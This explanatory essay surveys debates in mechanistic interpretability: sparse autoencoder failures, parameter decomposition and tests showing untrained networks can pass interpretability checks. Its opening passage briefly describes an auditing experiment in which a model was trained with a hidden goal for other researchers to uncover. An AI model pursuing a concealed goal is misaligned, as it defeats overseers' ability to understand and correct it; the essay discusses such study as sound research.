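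Researchers can instead create the danger themselves, which lets them test methods on rare or concealed behaviour with a known answer. Google DeepMind cites an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. But these researchers had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could succeed by searching the text. The DeepMind team doubts that such a search would work on a real case.

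Another reply is that no single description has to capture every concept. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda in 2025, summarises Nanda's hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would miss a given concept about 19% of the time. A second technique with the same success rate would reduce that to about 4% if the two failed independently, but the figure would stay close to 19% if both tended to miss the same unusual concepts.

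## The view that features misdescribe the mechanism

Nanda's hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts assumes that the model has a definite set of concepts and that researchers' tools can find them. Critics of feature descriptions doubt this. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the *activations*, which help explain statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from features of the *model*, which the network's own computations use. A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, which reflect the text that researchers feed into the network as well as what the network does with it. The directions the autoencoder finds also depend on its size and training objective.

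Shi and colleagues report that activity in one layer of a language model varied a great deal along a single direction, and that an ordinary sparse autoencoder devoted 593 of its *latents* to a cluster around it. Latents are entries in the autoencoder's dictionary, which the network may or may not use. Replacing the activity along that direction with activity from other inputs, at positions after the first, barely changed the network's output. A second autoencoder, trained to preserve the network's output and later activations, gave the cluster only two latents. The first autoencoder had described the activations accurately, but hundreds of its latents represented variation that the network hardly used.

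This doesn't show that autoencoders usually fail. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one author agrees that the argument isn't conclusive, but insists that a structure can be present in the activations without the model using it.

### Parts that correspond to parts

This criticism draws on a philosophical account of explanation in neuroscience that David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. On their account, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. The model may omit some parts and simplify others. Accurate prediction alone doesn't make it an explanation. One of their examples is the difference-of-Gaussians formula, which can summarise the responses of cells in the visual system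 very well. On this view, the formula explains a cell's responses only if something in the circuit supplies the narrow excitation and something else supplies the wider inhibition that the formula subtracts.

By this standard, a list of latents explains a layer's role only if later layers respond to the latents as separate quantities and the connections researchers draw between latents match real causal connections. Reconstructing the activations accurately doesn't show that either condition holds. The standard fits how Williams and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability, which is partly by its aim of uncovering the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

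Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that researchers should treat mechanisms as basic and define features in terms of them. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he uses Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions to argue that the field has had two waves of research and the second is now in crisis. According to elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Sharkey thinks interpretability researchers took their concepts from computational neuroscience without checking whether they suit artificial networks. He would instead define features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". For example, "is in French" would be a feature of a network if French text activates some mechanism that other text does not, whether or not a single direction represents it.

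Sharkey calls his essay "vague and handwavy". A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* showed how easily someone could adapt its last few sections to promote a rival paradigm called "Activation Decomposition". The objection has some merit, because defining features by mechanisms only helps if researchers can find the mechanisms without relying on features.

Critics target the strong feature hypothesis. In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a feature is a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model, and the strong hypothesis implies that researchers can usefully break down any mechanism into such directions. A single mechanism that can't be usefully broken down this way would count against the strong hypothesis, but not against the weaker claim that many directions have specific functions, which is all that some defenders need.

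### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the network predicts text. OpenAI researchers did this to one layer of GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million latents, and the model performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure for comparison with its own method.

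The figure sounds worse than it is, because networks improve fastest early in training. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues study, the last 88% of the training compute lowered the loss from 2.94 to 2.71. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next word, so p is typically about a fifth lower at a loss of 2.94 than at 2.71. That's a noticeable decline, but the model still works. But the GPT-4 experiment replaced only one layer, and explaining the whole network requires describing every layer.

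A larger dictionary helps, though with diminishing returns. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the share of variance that autoencoders leave unexplained with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million and 20% for 16 million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues point out that this floor is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes tested, so it doesn't prove that every method would leave a remainder.

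Engels and colleagues found that the remainder is partly predictable from the original activations. Depending on the autoencoder, a linear formula accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, averaged over the layer's coordinates. A similar formula for the remainder's squared size accounted for 70% to 95%. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on largely the same pieces of text as smaller ones, which suggests that they systematically miss something.

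### Error terms in attribution graphs

The remainder becomes part of the explanation when researchers trace how features affect one another. They often do this with a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates the computation of part of a layer instead of reconstructing its activations. A *cross-layer transcoder* takes activations at one layer as input and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then draw an *attribution graph* of the latents active on a particular prompt, with arrows showing how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the answer.

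A transcoder's imitation is inexact, so the graph also contains an error term for each layer and position in the text. Each term is the difference between what the real network computed and what the transcoder computed. Adding these terms makes the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt.

Suppose part of a layer adds 10 points to the score of "Paris". The transcoder's latents account for 7, so the error term is 3. If a researcher halves that part's input, the latents' contribution might fall to 3.5. The error term is a fixed number, so the graph predicts 3.5 + 3 = 6.5. But if the missing computation depends on the same input, the real contribution might fall to 5. The exact match on the original prompt doesn't show whether the graph's predictions will hold when the input changes.

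For an 18-layer model, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) calculated how much of the influence between prompt and answer travels along paths that avoid error terms. The share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder, against 37% for a set of transcoders that each cover a single layer. The remaining 39% passes through error terms, which stand for computation that nobody has explained. Part of the improvement comes from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to include an error term. If every step has the same chance of avoiding an error term, shorter paths alone would have raised the share from 37% to about 54%.

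The graphs leave out another part of the mechanism because they treat attention as fixed. *Attention* is the process that determines which earlier words a language model draws information from. An attribution graph can show what information moved from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the model drew on that earlier word. Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

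Circuits made from ordinary sparse autoencoders also depend on their error terms. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 latents could account for most of a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This is strong evidence for latents as a compact description. But removing the error terms where latents described the running total of all the layers' outputs severely disrupted the model.

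Defenders think a remainder is tolerable if they can bound its effects, as physicists can with the terms they drop from the virial expansion. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since the harm from replacing activations grew in proportion to the size of the error. But their result covers only the inputs they tested, and an intervention can change the error term as well as the latents. To predict the effects of interventions from a graph, researchers would need a bound that also covers those changes.

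### Splitting and the choice of resolution

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a general one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A latent for apostrophes might become separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. Defenders reply that we should expect this when the resolution changes. A map of a country shows a city as a dot and a street map shows its districts, and neither is wrong. Analysing the same computation at several levels can be useful.

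However, dictionaries also split features when there is nothing finer to find. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated artificial activations from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so the correct number of features was two. They then compared the best possible dictionary with two latents to a randomly constructed one with 1,000. They report that the random dictionary scored better on the usual training objective, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for activity, unless the penalty was very heavy. The result holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more activations wouldn't fix the problem.

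Curved features have a similar effect. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs only two dimensions. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one latent at a time to describe a point on a circle of radius 1. The error can be as large as 0.38 with 8 evenly spaced directions, but is at most 0.05 with 64. So adding latents, each covering a smaller arc, keeps improving the objective. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of autoencoder. Accuracy kept improving as they allowed more latents for a curved feature, well beyond the number of dimensions the feature occupied.

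Splitting alone therefore doesn't show whether a finer dictionary has found finer parts of the mechanism. If it has, the new latents should have different effects when researchers intervene on them. Makelov and colleagues found that an autoencoder had distributed a binary property in GPT-2 small, concerning a name's position in a sentence, over at least ten latents. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different effects.

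The comparison with a map also assumes that the coarse and fine descriptions fit together. In the Ising chain, physicists can calculate the coarse coupling from the fine ones. Researchers have no comparable rule for getting from a large dictionary to a small one, although work on scale-aware interpretability aims to provide something similar. One study suggests that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of simpler components. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 latents, and about four used for each direction, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions.

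### When a general feature goes silent

*Absorption* is a worse defect, because it can make a latent's label misleading. Suppose a network represents both "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". The first feature is present whenever the second is. A sparse autoencoder can describe the two features faithfully, or it can add the "begins with S" direction to the *short* latent's direction and switch off the "begins with S" latent whenever that word appears.

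| Word | Faithful latents: "begins with S", "is *short*" | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| *sand* | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *short* | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. But the total activity for *short* is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the second scores better on the training objective. A researcher who looks only at the general latent would see that it responds to many words beginning with S, label it as a feature for that first letter, and wrongly infer that the network doesn't register the first letter of *short*. Absorption occurs here even if the two original directions are at right angles, so it doesn't depend on superposition.

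David Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for words beginning with S did not activate on *short*, but a latent for that particular word did. When they set the word's latent to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, fell by more than 6 points. Zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the word's latent that pointed in a probe's "begins with S" direction. This is convincing evidence for one latent. Their wider survey found average absorption rates of up to about 35%, but it covered only spelling and depended on thresholds set by hand.

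*Matryoshka* autoencoders reduce absorption considerably by training nested groups of latents. The first 1,000 latents, for example, must reconstruct the activations as well as they can without help, then the first 4,000, and so on. The early latents therefore can't rely on later, more specialised ones for part of the reconstruction. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on the first-letter test and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Defenders can reasonably say that absorption is a fault of particular autoencoders and not of feature descriptions in general. However, the researcher imposes the nesting, so the resulting hierarchy is not evidence that the network organises its features that way.

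### Do two training runs find the same features?

If latents are real parts of a network, two autoencoders that start from different random values should find the same ones. The evidence on this is mixed. When Leask and colleagues trained two small autoencoders on the same activations, 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But autoencoders learn different latents on each run when researchers train them only to preserve the network's output, which seems like the natural remedy for latents that describe unused structure. Training them to match later activations as well makes the latents stable again.

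Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly had weak effects and responded to rare details of wording. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but they tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces. If the network uses no particular axes within such a subspace, the subspace is real but the individual latents are partly artefacts of the autoencoder.

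*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting, absorption and instability between runs among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Defenders and critics agree that these defects exist, but disagree about whether better autoencoders can fix them or whether researchers should decompose something else.

### Decomposing the weights instead

The main alternative is *parameter decomposition*, which divides up the network's weights. A weight matrix W turns the input x of a layer into Wx. Researchers write it as a sum of simple pieces:

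W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures x along its direction v and writes that amount along its direction u. If x has no component along v, the piece contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output on that input. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes this decomposition as "unmerging", as if someone had merged many small specialist networks into one and researchers were trying to recover them.

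Every combination of pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights, which is an advantage over transcoders. A transcoder has a different and usually much wider architecture, so it can learn computations that the original network could not carry out.

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four conditions. They should add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary on any one input, each should be simple, and switching off the unnecessary ones in any combination should leave the output unchanged. An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. Training then multiplies the piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. Some multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the output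 as much as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

The last condition is close to Sullivan's elimination rule, but it uses an adversarial search because trying every subset is impossible. To see why the condition matters, suppose a network multiplies a number by 1, whatever the language of the text. A spurious decomposition has a piece of weight 1 for French text, another piece of weight 1 for English text and a third piece of weight −1 that is supposedly never important. The weights add up to 1, as they should. On French text, the French piece alone gives the right answer, but leaving the English piece on as well doubles the answer, and leaving the third piece on instead makes it zero. The adversarial test therefore rejects this decomposition, although a test that removes all the unimportant pieces together would accept it.

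### From toy models to a small language model

The first version of the method worked in toy models with known mechanisms, but it was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version with random multipliers that needs less compute and identified the known mechanisms more accurately. Goodfire illustrates it with a network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. The method recovered each of the five directions as a separate piece.

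The adversarial version is the first that researchers have applied to all of a language model except its word embeddings. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever appreciably important. On average, 205 were important at any one position in a text. The table gives the model's loss with different pieces switched on, and the share of the original training compute at which the model reached the same loss.

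| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

By this measure, the short description, which uses only the important pieces, therefore loses about as much as the GPT-4 autoencoder did, though it covers every layer rather than one. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size.

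The result on splitting is much better. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The pieces also reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

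Parameter decomposition can also describe attention, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. Most language models divide each attention layer into several *heads*, and earlier researchers mainly studied them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that works across several heads to make the model attend to recent words. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect.

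The method does less well on its own strictest test. The researchers used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's. After 20 steps, the altered model's probabilities for the words the original expected were lower by a factor of about 2.3, on a geometric average. After 160 steps, the factor was about 90 billion. The right combination of these pieces can therefore change the output completely.

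Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, though they have no settled answer to how much is enough. An adversary can make a description fail by lining up tiny interference effects, as in the earlier case of 1,000 neglected directions, so a test that allowed no such failures might rule out descriptions that are correct for every practical purpose. They call their own short description "mostly mechanistically faithful". This is reasonable, but it makes the description an idealisation, since it treats small effects as zero within a range of validity that nobody has yet worked out.

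Other problems resemble those of autoencoders. Some pieces seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the readout is positive or negative. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a piece is. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them. They also note that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Chirimuuta's warning about reflex theory therefore applies to weights as much as to features.

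Scale is the most obvious limitation. Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the largest demonstrations used models with about 100 million parameters, 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the models for which researchers have published large collections of autoencoders.

### Six levels of claim

Some of this disagreement arises because people are defending claims of different strength. The table applies Shi and colleagues' six levels to the evidence above. Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones, since a network might respond to an intervention on a direction that is not exactly one the network uses.

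| Level | What must be true | Latents | Pieces of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | Some decoder gets information about the feature from the layer | Well supported for many properties | Not the aim of the method |
| 2. Accessible | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's strength to within a stated error | Supported for some properties, though ordinary probes usually do better | Not the aim of the method |
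| 3. Identified | The method finds the network's own directions | Doubtful, because of splitting and absorption | Shown in toy models, with indirect evidence from one small language model |
| 4. Substitutable | The network behaves the same with the description in place of the original | Approximately, or exactly on one prompt if error terms are included | Approximately |
| 5. Causally used | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Supported for selected latents | Supported for a few pieces |
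| 6. Mechanistically faithful | The description predicts interventions that researchers did not use to build it | Weak evidence | The stated aim, but long adversarial searches break the description |

The strongest evidence for latents is at level 5. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so the classifier could rely on gender instead. A person then read descriptions of 67 latents that affected its answers and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%, but stayed at 24% when 55 latents were switched off at random. The descriptions were accurate enough for someone to repair the classifier, even if the latents give a flawed account of the whole mechanism.

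Success at level 5 still requires evidence about which pathway produced the effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that patching along a subspace can have the intended effect on behaviour by activating a different pathway. The swap in the earlier example did this through a unit that is normally constant.

At level 6, the most direct evidence comes from a preliminary Anthropic experiment in May 2026, which Shi and colleagues describe. A language model had to pick which of several similar latents would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.46 when it saw only the texts that most activated each latent. It scored 0.38 when it also saw the later latents that each one affected, and 0.36 when it saw the words each latent promoted as well. The graph's connections therefore contain some information about the mechanism, but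 the predictions were still much closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Nobody has published a comparable test for pieces of weights, and Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of either cross-layer transcoders or adversarial parameter decomposition.

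## Can incompatible descriptions pass the same tests?

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small cubes in the scan separately. If 10,000 cubes contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will pass. The usual remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of cubes grows.

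Other problems in brain imaging were harder to fix. In a 2020 study, for example, research groups analysed the same scans to answer the same question and got different results.

The accounts of faithfulness above disagree about whether a network has one right coarse description or many. Tests can help settle this only if they reject wrong descriptions, so a first check is to run an interpretability method on a network that has learned nothing.

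### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses BERT, an early language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some components of the random network's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 1 in 20 significance threshold and without correcting for the number of tests. A probe trained on the activations also predicted whether reviews were positive better than guessing would.

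A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success has another cause. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a review that contains "terrible" still produces different activations from one that doesn't, and the probe can learn to use the difference. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

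With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The table shows the results for three kinds of probe. Pythia is a family of open language models.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
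| The location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Every layer is much better | The final layers are better |

In the experiment on places, the random networks kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers only reduced this to 38%. So most of what a probe recovers from a later layer was available before the network did any computation. The probe's raw score is therefore a poor measure of what the layers add, though they may still contain the information.

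Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. Others replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on every version and had a separate language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. They then tested whether that model could use a description to tell which highlighted words really activated the latent.

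In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for the trained one. Scores dropped to near chance only in a stricter control, where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, trained networks had a clearer advantage.

The latents of trained networks may still be meaningful. A random network responds consistently to each word, so a latent that activates only on "river" is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues also used a more specific measure, entropy, to see how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, it increased in later layers, as we would expect if later latents stood for more abstract properties. It stayed low in random networks, a difference that the usual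 score missed.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four groups:

- *Estimation error*: the result comes from too little data, a lucky random seed or a missing statistical correction.
- *Misspecification*: even the best description of the permitted kind fits badly. A researcher who permits only single directions will have this problem with days of the week arranged in a circle.
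- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible descriptions fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: a researcher shows that a probe can read some property and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

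Incompatible descriptions can pass the same tests for two main reasons. One is *underspecification*, where the observations are too weak to distinguish between descriptions. This mainly affects probes and autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by permitting fewer kinds of description. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several pathways that would each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects interventions such as ablation, and researchers can reduce it by trying more kinds of intervention.

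The earlier network that refuses harmful requests is overdetermined, because it refuses if either of two units, A and B, is on. Suppose a researcher describes it by keeping some of these units and fixing the others at zero. Keeping only A, only B, or both gives the right answer to every normal request. Choosing the smallest description eliminates the correct one, which keeps both units, and leaves a tie between A and B. If the researcher also switches each unit on and checks what each description predicts, only the one with both units predicts correctly every time.

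Interchange interventions add questions of this kind, so they can distinguish between descriptions that simple ablation can't. But they have their own weakness, which depends on how freely researchers may map between the network and the algorithm.

### Relabelling a network to fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any one-to-one map, then under a few assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. We would then learn nothing about how a particular network works by showing that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of it.

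A small example shows how this can happen. A network has to answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its hidden layer has two units that copy the inputs, and it answers "yes" if their values differ by more than 0.5. Someone proposes a different algorithm:

- V is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if at least one input is 1 and V is 0.

No part of the network computes whether both inputs are 1. But we can give every state of the hidden layer two labels, one for V and one for everything else. We correctly label the four states that the inputs produce. An interchange intervention then combines the V label from the source run with the other label from the base run, which can produce four new combinations. No input produces these combinations, so we can assign each one to any unused state of the layer. We choose a state for which the network happens to give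 the answer the algorithm predicts.

| Base input | V after the swap | Algorithm's answer | State we attach to the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | no | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | no | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | no | 0.3, 0.3 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0.9 |

All other swaps leave V unchanged, so the layer stays in its ordinary state and the network answers correctly. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. We could have done the same for an algorithm with a completely different first step.

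The theorem's five assumptions make this possible in general:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can, so there are always unused states.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so every ordinary state can have its own labels.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
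- The network already solves the task, which covers swaps that change nothing.

Sutter and colleagues think these are reasonable for real networks, though they concede that some networks can't produce every answer.

If we allow only rotations of the layer, the trick fails in this example. Suppose we swap along one direction from the input (1, 1) into (0, 0) and, separately, from (0, 0) into (1, 1). The two swaps change the difference between the two units by equal and opposite amounts. Since the difference is zero before each swap, it has the same size after both, and the network gives the same answer. But the algorithm requires "no" after the first swap and "yes" after the second.

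Researchers who search only for linear maps therefore rely on a substantial assumption, that networks store information linearly. If it is wrong, they will miss variables that the networks do store. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Allowing non-linear maps would catch such cases, but researchers would then need some other way to exclude maps like the one in the table. The dilemma in the paper's title is this choice between linear and non-linear maps.

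### Perfect scores from untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for three kinds of map: those that select individual units, those that rotate a layer, and those that transform a layer with an invertible neural network.

They first used a version of the task in which a network compares two pairs of objects. When the map was a rotation, the network matched the usual algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might infer that the third layer no longer stores the two comparisons separately. When the map was an invertible network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that inference. Even when the network being explained had random weights, the best maps scored over 80% on this yes-or-no task, where guessing would score about 50%.

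In the second task, a language model had to continue a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the invertible network found perfect matches in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The score for rotations was much closer to the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training.

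A model that fails at a task can still pass a test for implementing an algorithm for it, probably because the map, rather than the model, computes the answer. The map has access to everything the activations contain about the text, so it can learn which answer the algorithm would give and then produce activations that make the model give that answer.

Copying a variable from a run back into the same run would expose this, because a one-to-one map leaves the activations as they were and the untrained model gives its usual wrong answer. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the network solves the task. In practice, researchers can compare the score after swaps with the network's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues do, and distrust any map that makes the network look more competent than it is. That check wouldn't catch a map that attributes the wrong algorithm to a network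 that does solve the task.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The problem also arises with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check a large share of all possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and output "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

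They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed the rest of the network, then interpreted each unit in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose interchange interventions always had the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

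The counts grew quickly with the size of the network. With two units in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the first strategy and 8 by the second. With five units, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one match by the second strategy, and none had exactly one by the first. The counts fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason the counts are so high.

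Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were too big to search, but its last few layers, with three units each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. They note that this doesn't establish what happens in a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should explain why.

Some of these explanations may conflict less than one would expect from the totals. The search treats every unit as either on or off. If a unit adds the two inputs, its activations on the four possible input pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It then counts as an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5 and as an AND gate with a cutoff of 1.5. Saying that the unit adds its inputs would be more accurate than calling it either gate. Requiring the gates to fit together excludes many such readings, but some of the 45,500 explanations could still be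 different roundings of the same activations. The search also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, although a network with redundant parts might run it in both places.

These objections apply less easily to the result that two different algorithms each passed every interchange intervention in one network. The search only matched groups of units with the algorithms' variables, so the result didn't depend on an elaborate map.

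### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical and computational states, almost anything implements almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall whose molecules could be mapped onto a word processor. Many philosophers replied that the mapping must also preserve causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even when the mapping preserves causal relations.

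They accept the result. On their view, a network does implement all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each map specifies how to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm being a good explanation of it.

Their example is another circuit for comparing two pairs. It calculates the final answer in a single step from all four objects, and separately records whether the first pair matches. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can always work this out from the other two values, because the answer is "yes" only when both pairs match or neither does. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Most people would resist saying that it works this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reluctance to our sense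 of what makes a good explanation.

They think an implementation in the minimal sense would be about as much as we could ask for if we wanted only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, and they may also want to know what further training would do. Good explanations are therefore compact and continue to work in new situations. For example, someone who thinks a child compares pairs in general would expect the child to succeed with arrows as well as faces, and would drop the explanation if the child failed.

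This is a reasonable reply, but Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate one piece of support for it. They say the unnatural maps were so hard to find that even multilayered invertible networks couldn't learn them. That was true of only one algorithm in the pairs task, which copies the first object before comparing anything and never scored much above 50%. The invertible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms. The difficulty of finding such maps therefore does little to rule out bad explanations, so the reply depends on whether those explanations fail on new inputs.

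### Do the descriptions hold on new inputs?

The relabelled network in the table would fail quickly. We labelled the state (0.1, 0.1) "both inputs are 1". If a little noise turns the input (0, 0) into (0.1, 0.1), that label will apply even though both inputs are almost 0.

Sutter and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a language model. Their complex map scored almost perfectly on sentences it had not seen in training when the names were familiar, but poorly when all the names were new. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general rule about their order. This supports Geiger, Harding and Icard, but it also shows that an ordinary test on unseen examples can be too easy, since the researchers had to replace the names to expose the spurious map.

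More natural descriptions also have trouble with new inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuits and sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise, and Google DeepMind's probes built from autoencoder features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data. In the experiment with prices in Turkish lira, however, causal variables found with linear maps did help to predict a model's answers. So tests on new inputs can expose bad descriptions, including ones that use only linear maps or sparse features.

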